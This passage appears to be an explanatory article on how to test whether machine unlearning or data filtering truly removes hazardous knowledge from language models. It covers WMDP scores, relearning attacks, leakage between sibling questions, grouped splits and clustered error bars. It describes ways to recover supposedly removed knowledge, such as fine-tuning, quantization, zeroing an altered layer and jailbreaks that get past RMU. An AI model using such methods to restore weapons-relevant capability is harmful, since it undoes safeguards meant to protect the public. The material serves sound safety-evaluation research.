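# Grouped train-test splits for checking whether hazardous knowledge has been removed from a model

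## Removed, hidden or retaught: what a test of forgetting must tell apart

Some of what large language models learn from their training text could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers have two main ways of dealing with such knowledge. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge. Data filtering leaves the relevant documents out of the training data. Developers usually check either method by asking the finished model questions on the subject and counting the right answers. A low count can have several causes, so researchers have turned to a harder test, in which they train the model again on some of the removed facts and ask it about others. This test is valid only if the training facts do not give away the answers to the test questions. One way to prevent this is a grouped split,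 which puts all questions from one source in either the training set or the test set.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of unlearning as a changed system that neither exhibits nor retains what the examples in a "forget corpus" contain, and that performs as before on unrelated tasks. Developers therefore use a forget set of content to remove and a retain set of content to keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's parameters (its weights) to make the texts in the forget set less probable. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random vector and holds those on retained text steady. Neither method includes a step that finds a fact in the weights and deletes it, which is one reason to doubt that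 a fact is gone when it no longer appears in the model's output.

Filtering takes hazardous material out of the data before a model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) dropped documents containing terms on a blocklist, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtering took little compute compared with the training, but a developer who already has a finished model would have to train it again, which Deeb and Roger (2024) call impractical in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

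Whether knowledge is gone or only hidden matters most when outsiders can change the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor its inputs and outputs. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples), and the company cannot recall the copies. Letting customers fine-tune a model through an API carries some of the same risk, even though the provider keeps the weights. In either case, training a model to refuse gives little protection if the model still has the knowledge and fine-tuning can undo the refusals.

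### Why a score near chance does not settle the matter

Much of the research measures hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The benchmark is a proxy because its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. Experts removed sensitive material before release.

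The first results looked good. Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method called CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On an earlier edition of the question set, the model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. In its launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety claimed that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model "altogether".

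Later work gives several reasons to read such scores more cautiously. The clearest comes from quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Quantization adds no text and no training, so any knowledge that appears after it must already have been in the weights. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under 4-bit compression. The likely reason, which *KUDA* (2026) takes from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, is that rounding wipes out the parameter changes that unlearning made. *KUDA* presents a method that kept its effect at both 8 and 4 bits, but a method can pass this test without having removed the knowledge.

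*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) made simple, benign changes to the questions in popular benchmarks and found cases where supposedly unlearned information remained accessible. It also warns that vague unlearning targets can lead to methods that overfit to the test queries.

Researchers disagree about how much probing a model's activations can show. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that CUT does more than mask the knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that a probe can find information in the activations but is too weak to detect everything in the weights. They point to models unlearned with RMU, on which probes fail but jailbreaks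 (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) still succeed. Their objection seems logically sound to me, because if unlearning stops a fact from reaching the activations, a probe of the activations will miss it even if it remains in the weights.

The score can also mislead in the other direction, because a model with little knowledge of the subject can score well above 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and that three language models all answered 405 of them correctly from the options alone.

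### Three explanations for a recovery

A relearning attack goes beyond questioning the unlearned model by fine-tuning it to bring back the removed knowledge, then measuring how much returns. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), a model first unlearns a forget set that makes up 10% of the data, then trains on a random tenth of that set. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such attacks consistently do a lot of damage, with models quickly reproducing much of what they had supposedly lost from sparse cues, although some begin to avoid the topic instead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites work in which a single fine-tuning step was enough to bring knowledge back.

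What a recovery means depends on where the right answers came from. One possibility is that unlearning hid the knowledge and fine-tuning uncovered it. Deeb and Roger give an exact definition of the alternative, full removal, with a harmless example. The World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948. Suppose that history had gone differently and the year was 1949, and that a developer trained a model in each of these worlds and then unlearned the date. If the removal is complete, nobody can tell from the weights which world a model comes from. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning process, the condition is

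I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could practically guess. General knowledge of history rules out a WHO founded a million years ago, but it does not decide between 1948 and 1949.

Results in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) fit the hidden-knowledge explanation well. Fine-tuning on forget-set or related samples from one WMDP domain brought back knowledge in the other domain, while fine-tuning on irrelevant samples did not. Biology texts are unlikely to have taught the model answers about cybersecurity. A plausible explanation is that unlearning suppressed knowledge in both domains through a shared mechanism, which fine-tuning on one domain then weakened.

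The second possibility is that the fine-tuning data taught the knowledge again. If the attacker trains the model on the founding year of the WHO and then asks for that year, a right answer does not show whether the weights held it before. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that evaluations often inject information into the model, which makes prior knowledge hard to separate from the effects of the test. The speed of relearning does not settle the question either, because, as Deeb and Roger note, there is no reliable baseline for how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

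In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on articles from PubMed, a medical literature database. After about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of fine-tuning, compared with roughly 20 billion in pretraining, it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. Predicting medical prose is easier than answering questions about particular facts, and part of the gain may come from familiarity with the style. Still, the result shows that quick recovery is possible in a model whose developers withheld most of the subject from the start.

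The natural baseline is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that this is too expensive for large models, but smaller experiments can include one. In *Spectral Unlearning*, a model trained only on retained data revealed little of the forgotten content throughout relearning, which is good evidence that the fine-tuning data did not supply it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) formally states that this result is expected when the fine-tuning data do not overlap with the target data. Even without overlap, however, the fine-tuning data could supply the content, because two different documents can state the same fact.

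A third possibility is that the model learned the question format. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions can teach it to reply with a letter, or to exploit question writers' habits, such as making correct answers long. O'Brien and colleagues measured this effect by training their models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from which they had removed biology research. On WMDP biology questions without the known shortcuts, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and a filtered one from 33.87% to 35.83%. These gains are small, but the models had already been trained on many such questions, and a model with less practice might gain more. Fine-tuning could also raise scores by repairing damage from unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou class some updates as "globally destructive", meaning that they disturb general text about as much as the target domain, and fine-tuning may simply restore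 the damaged model's ability to answer questions.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a developer has unlearned a long list of twentieth-century events from a model, including the founding of the WHO in 1948 and the accession of Juan Carlos I as King of Spain in 1975. An attacker fine-tunes the model on the WHO date and then asks it four kinds of multiple-choice question, the last of which comes from a different source. A source is the document, fact or entity from which a set of questions derives, and questions that share a source are siblings. A paraphrase is the closest kind of sibling, but the table lists it separately.

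| Why accuracy rose | Trained question: "In what year did the WHO begin?" | Paraphrase: "The founding of the WHO took place in which year?" | Sibling: "In which decade did the WHO begin?" | Another source: "In what year did Juan Carlos I become king?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge was hidden | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| The data taught it again | Rises | Rises | Rises if the answer follows from 1948 | No change |
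| The model learned the format | Rises | Small rise at most | Small rise at most | Small rise at most |

The trained question is useless as evidence because the attacker supplied its answer. The paraphrase and the sibling are hardly better, since they can reveal that a model has memorised one string of words but cannot separate hidden knowledge from fresh teaching. Only the question about the king can do that, because nothing about the WHO implies 1975. A large rise on that question therefore suggests that the knowledge was in the weights all along. Mixing siblings with questions from other sources in one test set makes hidden knowledge harder to distinguish from fresh teaching.

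Format can also raise the score on the king, so it needs a further check. The examiner can ask for the year without offering options, or give the same fine-tuning to a control model that never learned either date. If the control improves as much as the unlearned model, the improvement is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

An unchanged score on the king is weaker evidence than a rise. Deeb and Roger concede that unlearning might have hidden each date in a different part of the model, so that uncovering one would not uncover the other. Models can also recover some facts by inference, and Barez and colleagues warn that they may reconstruct a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge that they kept. Arbitrary dates are convenient test items because models mostly cannot infer them, but much of practical science is far less arbitrary.

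### Withholding facts from the attacker or from the developer

The split described so far withholds some facts from the attacker. The developer unlearns both dates, the attacker receives one, and the examiner asks about the other to see whether it can be recovered. Deeb and Roger use this design in their protocol.

A split can also withhold facts from the developer. For example, the forget set includes the WHO date but not the date of the king's accession, although the developer wants to remove every such date. The examiner then tests whether the accession date was removed too. Ataee and Triantafillou make a related distinction between "untraining", which removes the influence of a specific forget set, and unlearning, which removes a broader concept. They place WMDP mainly under unlearning.

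Li and colleagues had this wider aim, and developed CUT without the WMDP questions because they wanted a method that generalises from limited samples. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and found similar accuracy on the private and public sets both before and after unlearning. That result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of wider removal because their biology forget set consisted of papers that question writers had used for WMDP. They therefore had the sources of the public questions, though not the questions themselves. If the private questions drew on the same papers, they tested removal of those papers' content and not of the wider field.

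Cybersecurity poses the opposite problem. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget corpus for keywords from the correct WMDP answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were accidental. If a model still scores above chance on cybersecurity questions after unlearning, the method may have erased everything in its forget set, and the remaining right answers may rest on knowledge the model learned from other sources.

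Siblings on both sides of the split distort the two tests in opposite directions. If the attacker's training data contain siblings of the test questions, the model learns the answers during fine-tuning, and the removal looks weaker than it was. The removal appears to reach further than it did when the developer's forget set contains siblings, because the test questions then cover facts the developer targeted directly.

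## Splitting questions by source: how it is done and why a random split fails

Deeb and Roger use T for the facts that the attacker trains on and V for those that the examiner holds back. The simplest way to make the two sets is to shuffle all the questions and put a fixed share in each. This row-level split never puts the same question in both sets, but it may put questions from the same source in both. A grouped split instead keeps all the questions from a source in the same set. When a question set has several questions per source, the choice between these two splits can by itself reverse the result of the test.

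### Where grouped splitting comes from

Researchers who predict illness from phone and wristband data face the same choice, because each patient contributes many recordings. They usually test a predictor by cross-validation, which trains it on part of the data and tests it on the rest. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* distinguishes record-wise cross-validation, which splits the data by event, from subject-wise cross-validation, which keeps all of a person's events on the same side of the split.

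Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued for subject-wise splits in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. As Little summarizes their reasoning in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a complex predictor can learn the link between a person's identity and their diagnosis. This raises its score on a record-wise test, so the score is a poor measure of how well it works on new patients. Saeb and colleagues argue more generally that validation data should have the same relationship to the training data as the data in actual use will have. For unlearning, this means V should contain facts that an attacker who holds T still lacks.

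Protein modellers face a version of this problem in which the groups are not labelled. Evolution copies and alters genes, so protein databases contain families of related molecules with similar sequences, and a random split puts close relatives in both the training and test sets. Modellers therefore commonly cluster the sequences by similarity and keep each cluster on one side of the split. They use similarity as a proxy for shared descent, which is not recorded, and must choose how similar two sequences have to be to count as related.

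*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) measured the overlap left by random splits in three widely used sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Although no exact duplicates remained, between 57.9% and 71.7% of the test answers also appeared as answers in the training set. Annotators then compared 1,000 test questions from each set with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. In the Natural Questions sample, 32.5% of the test questions had a paraphrase in training, as did 33.6% for TriviaQA and 27.5% for WebQuestions. For example, a test question about who led the conquest of the Incas matched a training question about which conquistador defeated the Incan empire.

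Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. FID looks up Wikipedia articles before it answers, while T5-11B and BART answer from their weights alone. The last system finds the training question with the most similar wording and returns that question's answer.

| System | All test questions | Question repeated in training | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
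|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Word-matching lookup | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

BART's overall score of 26.5% suggests a weak but real ability to answer factual questions, but it scored only 0.8% on new questions with new answers, which suggests almost no such ability. Some of that gap may exist because the new questions are harder, since Lewis and colleagues expected fewer of them to have common answers such as countries and famous people. Difficulty doesn't complicate the lookup's score of 22.2%, which comes entirely from overlap between the training and test sets because the lookup uses only the training questions.

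The table also shows that a shared answer is much less of a problem than a shared question. Many events happened in 1975, and learning the year of one does not teach a model the year of another. Keeping all questions with the same answer together would greatly limit how the questions can be split and do little to prevent leakage.

### How a random split teaches the answers

Suppose an examiner writes 5 questions on each of 100 documents and holds out 100 of the 500 questions at random. A held-out question has 4 siblings. None of them is in the training set only if all 4 are among the other 99 held-out questions, out of 499 questions that remain. The probability of this is

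(99 · 98 · 97 · 96) / (499 · 498 · 497 · 496) ≈ 0.0015,

or about 0.15%. Questions without a sibling in training can only come from a document whose 5 questions all landed in the held-out set, and about 97 random splits in 100 contain no such document.

Having fewer questions per document helps, but not enough. If the same 500 questions come from 250 documents with 2 questions each, the probability that a held-out question has no sibling in training is 99/499, or about 20%, so about four in five held-out questions still have one. This probability is roughly the held-out share of the questions raised to the power of the number of siblings, which gives 0.2⁴ for four siblings and 0.2¹ for one.

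A sibling does not always give the answer away. The city where the WHO has its headquarters says nothing about its founding year. Suppose, then, that fine-tuning on T reveals the answers to only half of the held-out questions, and that the model guesses among four options on the others. Its expected accuracy is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 25% = 62.5%.

The calculation assumes a model that knew none of the answers before fine-tuning, so the removal was complete and the whole gain came from T. But if the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model scored 25% before the attack, the attack would seem to have brought back 37.5 of the 45 lost points, and an examiner would naturally conclude that unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it. Without leakage, meaning information in T that helps with V, the same model would stay at about 25%.

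### Building the groups

The following procedure puts these ideas together.

1. Record the source of every question when writing it: the document, the passage and the fact on which the answer rests. Reconstructing this later takes much longer and involves guesswork.
2. Link any two questions that share a document, rest on the same fact or have nearly the same meaning. To find similar meanings, use a program that turns each question and its answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and link the pairs whose embeddings lie close together.
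3. Take the connected components as groups. If each question is a point and each link a line, a connected component contains every point that one can reach from a given point by following lines.
4. Assign whole groups to folds (parts of roughly equal size) at random. Use one fold as V and the others as T, then repeat the test with another fold as V.
5. Find the closest question in T for each question in V, sort these pairs by closeness and read the closest ones by hand. If one question in a pair gives away the other, add a link and build the groups again.
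6. Give the same fine-tuning to a never-taught control, a model that never learned T or V, and measure its accuracy on V.

As an example of the third step, an article on the WHO yields one question about the year the WHO was founded and another about the city where it has its headquarters. A history of the United Nations yields one question about which UN health agency dates from 1948 and another about the year the UN was founded. The question about the WHO's founding year and the one about the health agency rest on the same fact, so a link joins the two documents and all four questions form one group. The questions about the WHO's headquarters and the UN's founding year therefore stay together, even though they have little to do with each other. A question about the accession of Juan Carlos I, from a history of Spain, remains in a group of its own.

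Joining questions through intermediates is cautious, but it can make groups too large. If the threshold for similar meaning is loose, chains of weak links can join most of a question set into one group, leaving no useful split. The examiner can tighten the threshold or delete the few questions that bridge large groups. Deleting those questions is usually safer, because a tighter threshold also removes important links.

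The control catches leaks that the earlier steps missed. Deeb and Roger ran one on a set of invented names with random birth years. Their best accuracy with a model that had never seen the names was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. On their 157 test questions, a guesser's score in a single run has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and picking the best of several runs raises the score further. The excess is therefore weak evidence of leakage.

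A control is easy to find for invented facts, because no existing model has learned them. For real facts, the examiner needs a model trained on data that left them out, such as the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Even a control that stays at chance does not rule out every leak, because a model with some related knowledge may get more from a hint than a model with none. Suppose unlearning removed the founding year of the WHO but left the knowledge that the WHO and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights date from the same year. A training question about the Declaration's year would then let the unlearned model infer the WHO's founding year, but it would not help the control, which never learned that the two years match.

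### Grouping or deleting near-duplicates

An examiner can also delete questions until no two remaining questions are very similar. Deeb and Roger did this with WMDP, removing skill questions and near-duplicates, and kept 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They report that the filter removed most of the deleted questions unnecessarily.

| | Grouping by source | Deleting near-duplicates |
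|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Every question, including several per source | One question from each set of similar ones |
| Loses | Some control over the size and topic of each fold | Many questions, including distinct ones with similar wording |
| Misses | Connections that nobody recorded or detected | Siblings with different wording |

Deletion needs no record of sources, so it works on a public benchmark released without one, and the remaining questions are closer to independent. But it relies on similarity in wording or general meaning, and neither shows reliably whether one answer gives away another. Lewis and colleagues checked 100 of their overlapping pairs and found that 81 differed by only one or two words, which a similarity filter should catch. Another 14 required some recognition of paraphrase, and 5 required more. In one of the hard pairs, the answer to both questions is the same English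 island. One question describes it as the home of two saints, and the other mentions a monastery and a 1970s folk-rock band with the same name as the island.

A stricter filter finds more such pairs but also produces more false positives. A false positive does much less harm under grouping, because it only keeps two questions on the same side of the split, and both remain in use. This is a good reason to prefer grouping when the sources are known. The examiner can also combine the two methods by deleting plain repeats, which add nothing to the test, and grouping everything else.

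### When two documents state the same fact

Grouping by document alone would have failed in the WHO example, because the article and the UN history both state that the WHO began in 1948. If the article is in T and the history is in V, the attacker's training data contain the answer to a test question even though no document is on both sides. Linking documents that share a fact prevents this, but someone has to notice the shared fact.

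Such repetition can be common. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used a program to extract facts from MUSE, a public unlearning benchmark built from news articles and books. Each fact consisted of two entities and the relation between them, such as "Harry Potter", "attends", "Hogwarts School". Of the 24,763 facts from the news forget set, 31.7% also appeared in the retain set. For the books, it was 33.7% of 41,123 facts.

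These figures are rough. When Jiang and colleagues checked samples by hand, they rated the accuracy of the extracted facts at 0.76 for news and 0.61 for books. Their program counted a fact as shared only if both entities and the relation matched exactly, so it missed shared facts that the two sets express differently. They also compared a forget set with a retain set, rather than T with V. Still, two halves of one forget set cover the same subject, so they are unlikely to share much less.

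The overlap roughly doubled the score on the news questions. Jiang and colleagues tested a model after Task Vector unlearning, which subtracts from the weights the changes that training on the forget set produces. By their stricter word-matching measure, the model still gave the reference answer to 18,166 of 126,224 questions (14.4%), but to only 4,853 of 69,609 (7.0%) after they removed the questions on shared facts. A higher score on forget-set questions means that the model remembers more, so the overlap made unlearning look less effective than it was. Jiang and colleagues describe the overlap as exaggerating the effectiveness of unlearning, which is the opposite of what their results show. Facts shared between T and V also make unlearning look less effective in a relearning test.

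Jiang and colleagues also found that MUSE's questions cover only 0.78% of the facts in the news forget set and 7.11% of those in the books, by a measure that probably overstates the true coverage. Such low coverage makes leaks harder to find when the attacker fine-tunes on documents as well as questions. T then includes every fact in those documents, and most of these facts have no matching question. One of them may be the answer to a question in V, and comparing questions with questions won't reveal it. The examiner should therefore search the full text of the training documents for the facts that V tests.

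A record of sources is incomplete in a similar way, because it names the document a question came from but not every document that contains the answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Cite Pretrain*, where they trained models to name the training document behind an answer. They merged near-duplicate documents before assigning identifiers, but they warn that a document other than the recorded one may still support the answer.

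### Why groups are the sample size

Grouping prevents leakage between questions from the same document, but it makes the test less precise. In the example with 500 questions, a random choice of 100 draws on about 67 of the 100 documents, while a grouped choice draws on only 20. A model will probably get most of the 5 questions on a document right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it has kept the content, so each further question on a document adds less information than the first.

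Statisticians describe this with the intracluster correlation, ρ. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines it as the variance between groups divided by the total variance, between and within groups. If ρ is 0, siblings are no more alike than any other questions, and if ρ is 1, a model gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. For groups of m questions, the design effect is

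DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 100 questions are as informative as about 33 independent ones. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 10 points to about 17. An examiner who ignored the grouping would therefore find a 15-point recovery convincing when it is inconclusive.

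A ρ of 0.5 seems high but not far-fetched. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values in practice between 0 and 0.20, although the range is wide. At 0.2, the 100 questions would give as much information as about 56 independent ones. Correlations can be stronger in tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors computed with and without allowing for groups. For DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the grouped standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.5 if the groups are of equal size. The same conversion gives roughly 0.3 for MGSM, which has each mathematics problem in ten languages, and only about 0.1 for RACE-H, another reading test.

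An examiner with finished results does not have to guess ρ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the observed scores and allow for groups of different sizes:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the mean score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get sibling questions right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. The same method works for comparing an unlearned model with a never-taught control. Both answer the same questions, so Miller advises first taking the difference between their scores on each question, which usually makes the comparison more precise.

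The groups in this formula should be the ones the examiner used for the split. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need to cluster depends on how researchers drew the sample or assigned the treatment. In a grouped split, the examiner assigns whole groups to T or V. Deeb and Roger give a margin of error of about 5.5 points for their accuracies, treating two test sets of 157 questions as 314 independent questions. That is defensible if the questions have little in common. If they came in groups with a design effect of 3, the margin would be about 9.6 points.

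With only a few groups, even clustered standard errors are too small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. Intervals from the clustered formula contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group, scattered around an overall accuracy, gave intervals that contained it as often as they should across the different sizes. An examiner with 20 groups in V should use such a model.

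Writing more questions about the same documents adds little precision. With 20 documents and a ρ of 0.5, adding questions can never give more precision than 40 independent questions would, whereas 100 documents with one question each give the precision of 100. If the examiner cannot find more documents, they can rotate the folds so that every group serves once in V, but this requires a separate fine-tuning run for each fold.

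## 2024: from relearning tests that leaked answers to a test with independent facts

In early 2024, researchers who ran relearning tests on language models trained them on text from the material they should have forgotten, and some of that text answered the test questions. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran one such test on a model from which Eldan and Russinovich had tried to remove the Harry Potter novels. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on text in which generic words replaced the books' names and terms, and they released the result so that outsiders could probe it adversarially (*Who's Harry Potter?*, 2023).

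Lynch and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge with Familiarity, a score that Eldan and Russinovich had introduced. The model continues a passage about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3. The top grade earns 1 point and requires a name or detail unique to the books and absent from the prompt. A detail that only fits the theme, such as a wizard, earns 0.2 points, and anything less earns 0. Familiarity is the average over all prompts. The unlearned model scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original model, so the original must have scored about 0.39.

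For the relearning test, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on five-sentence excerpts from the first three of the seven books. They used either 800 sentences (about 1% of the series) or 8,000 (about 10%). With 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to the original model's score before any fine-tuning, but it still scored below the original model fine-tuned on the same excerpts.

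The model could have learned much of this knowledge from the excerpts, so the result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, point out that the first three books directly answer some of the prompts, such as one about the names of Harry Potter's friends. Lynch and colleagues describe Familiarity as requiring knowledge of the entire series, but GPT-4, which scores the answers, gives full marks for any name from the books that is missing from the prompt. A model with no earlier training on Harry Potter could therefore learn "Hermione" from the excerpts and earn a full point with it on a prompt about the last book. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the series summaries they put into the prompt in a separate test, but they describe no such precaution for the fine-tuning.

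An older measure, relearning time, does not separate training from test data at all. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines it as the number of epochs (passes through the data) that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the forgotten data. Chundawat and colleagues refined it into the Anamnesis Index, which *CovarNav* (2023) uses to test image classifiers. It compares the unlearned model with a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data:

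Anamnesis Index = r(unlearned model) / r(model trained from scratch).

Here r is the number of training steps a model needs to come within a set margin of the original accuracy. If the unlearned model needs 20 steps and the other model needs 100, the index is 0.2, and a value this far below 1 implies that the unlearned model kept some of the information. Both models train on the same data, so the comparison accounts for what they learn from it. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) still uses a comparison of this kind. It fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set for five epochs and compares its accuracy after each epoch with that of a retrained model.

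For a large language model, computing the denominator would require a second pretraining run, and the numerator means little without the denominator. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) adds that the time in seconds gives little insight into how the model relearns. Deeb and Roger raise the more serious objection that some methods aim to make fine-tuning slow or difficult, and these can lengthen relearning time without removing any knowledge.

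### Training text too thin to answer the test

Hu and colleagues changed the training text instead of adding a baseline. In their attack, which they call benign relearning, the attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model but does not have the original model or the complete forget set. The training text may be related to the test questions but must not contain their answers. It comes either from a part of the forget set that lacks the answers or from public sources.

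They tried the first option on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on the benchmark and then used gradient ascent to unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten of the authors. The attacker's text mentioned only one book by each author, and the test asked for the others. One of the authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. The unlearned model named "Tensor Law" as his second book. After fine-tuning on questions that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, it named *Le Petit Sultan*.

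The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning. After 30 steps of unlearning, it succeeded between 20% and 40% of the time, depending on how long the relearning lasted. Longer relearning did not always work better. After 48 steps of it, one model invented "Promise by the River Algiers", apparently imitating the title in its training text.

Hu and colleagues also gave the same text to a Phi-1.5 model that had never learned about the authors, and its success rate was 0%. This never-taught control makes the TOFU result much more convincing than the earlier Harry Potter test. The split did not group questions by author, so questions about the same author fell on both sides, but the control suggests that this did no harm. Nobody can work out the title of one invented book from the title of another. However, the sample included only ten authors.

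In their own Harry Potter test, they removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the training text and asked ten questions whose answer is Hermione Granger. The unlearned model answered one of them with "Emily", and the relearned model answered it correctly. Relearning again succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning. Since the name was nowhere in the training text, the model must have kept it in its weights. But all ten questions test the same fact, so the result shows little about how much else the model kept.

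The evidence on hazardous knowledge is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles related to them and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background. They told GPT-4 to leave out the answers and used a language model to filter out any it included anyway. For the test, they took 70 WMDP questions, removed the answer options and had GPT-4 grade the written replies from 1 to 10. In one case, the average score was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning.

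They also tested multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP with different training texts:

| Text used for relearning | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.67% |
| Gibberish | 25.05% |
| General background in German | 43.76% |
| General background in English | 47.79% |

The gibberish result makes it unlikely that just any fine-tuning would have repaired the model. It doesn't show whether the background text uncovered knowledge or taught it, because more relevant text should both uncover more and teach more. Background text can help a model rule out wrong options even if it never states the right one. For TOFU and their other fine-tuned datasets, Hu and colleagues ran controls on models that had never been taught the material, but they did not do this for WMDP. A 23-point gain is a lot to learn from a few general paragraphs, so hidden knowledge probably explains most of it, but how much is uncertain.

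The results also depended on the form of the questions. After RMU unlearning, relearning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.86% to 48.12%, close to the original 51.77%. The grade for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 for the original model, and most of the answers repeated a single token. When Hu and colleagues set the layer that RMU had altered to zero before relearning, the grade rose to 4.84, although multiple-choice accuracy was lower, at 40.29%. Someone who tested only written answers after ordinary relearning would have concluded that RMU had removed almost all of the knowledge.

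### Why a link between two facts helps the attacker

To study when relearning works, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of common names until it could reproduce them exactly. In some of these lists, "Mark" followed "Anthony" at several points. They then made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, and fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so the attacker's text never contained the pair. The table gives the share of 100 test prompts on which the model produced the pair again.

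| Steps of relearning | Pair appeared once in the original data | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The more often the model had seen the two names together, the more easily one brought back the other. Other training texts worked less well, with a list of English women's names recovering the pair on 20% of prompts and gibberish on 9%.

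The column of zeros shows why negative results are hard to interpret. The model had learned its lists exactly, but relearning never recovered a pair it had seen only once. Unlearning may have erased such a weak association, or the attack may have failed to recover it, and the score would be zero in either case.

Training text closely related to the test questions is more likely to uncover hidden knowledge, but also more likely to give away the answers. Hu and colleagues handled this by checking the text against the questions, which works for a book title or a name but is much less reliable for a scientific subject. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) likewise fine-tuned on text that shared very little information with the unlearned knowledge.

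In an October 2024 paper, Deeb and Roger let the attacker train on facts that the developer had tried to remove, in the same format as the test, but they chose the facts so that knowing one would not help anyone guess another.

### What counts as removal

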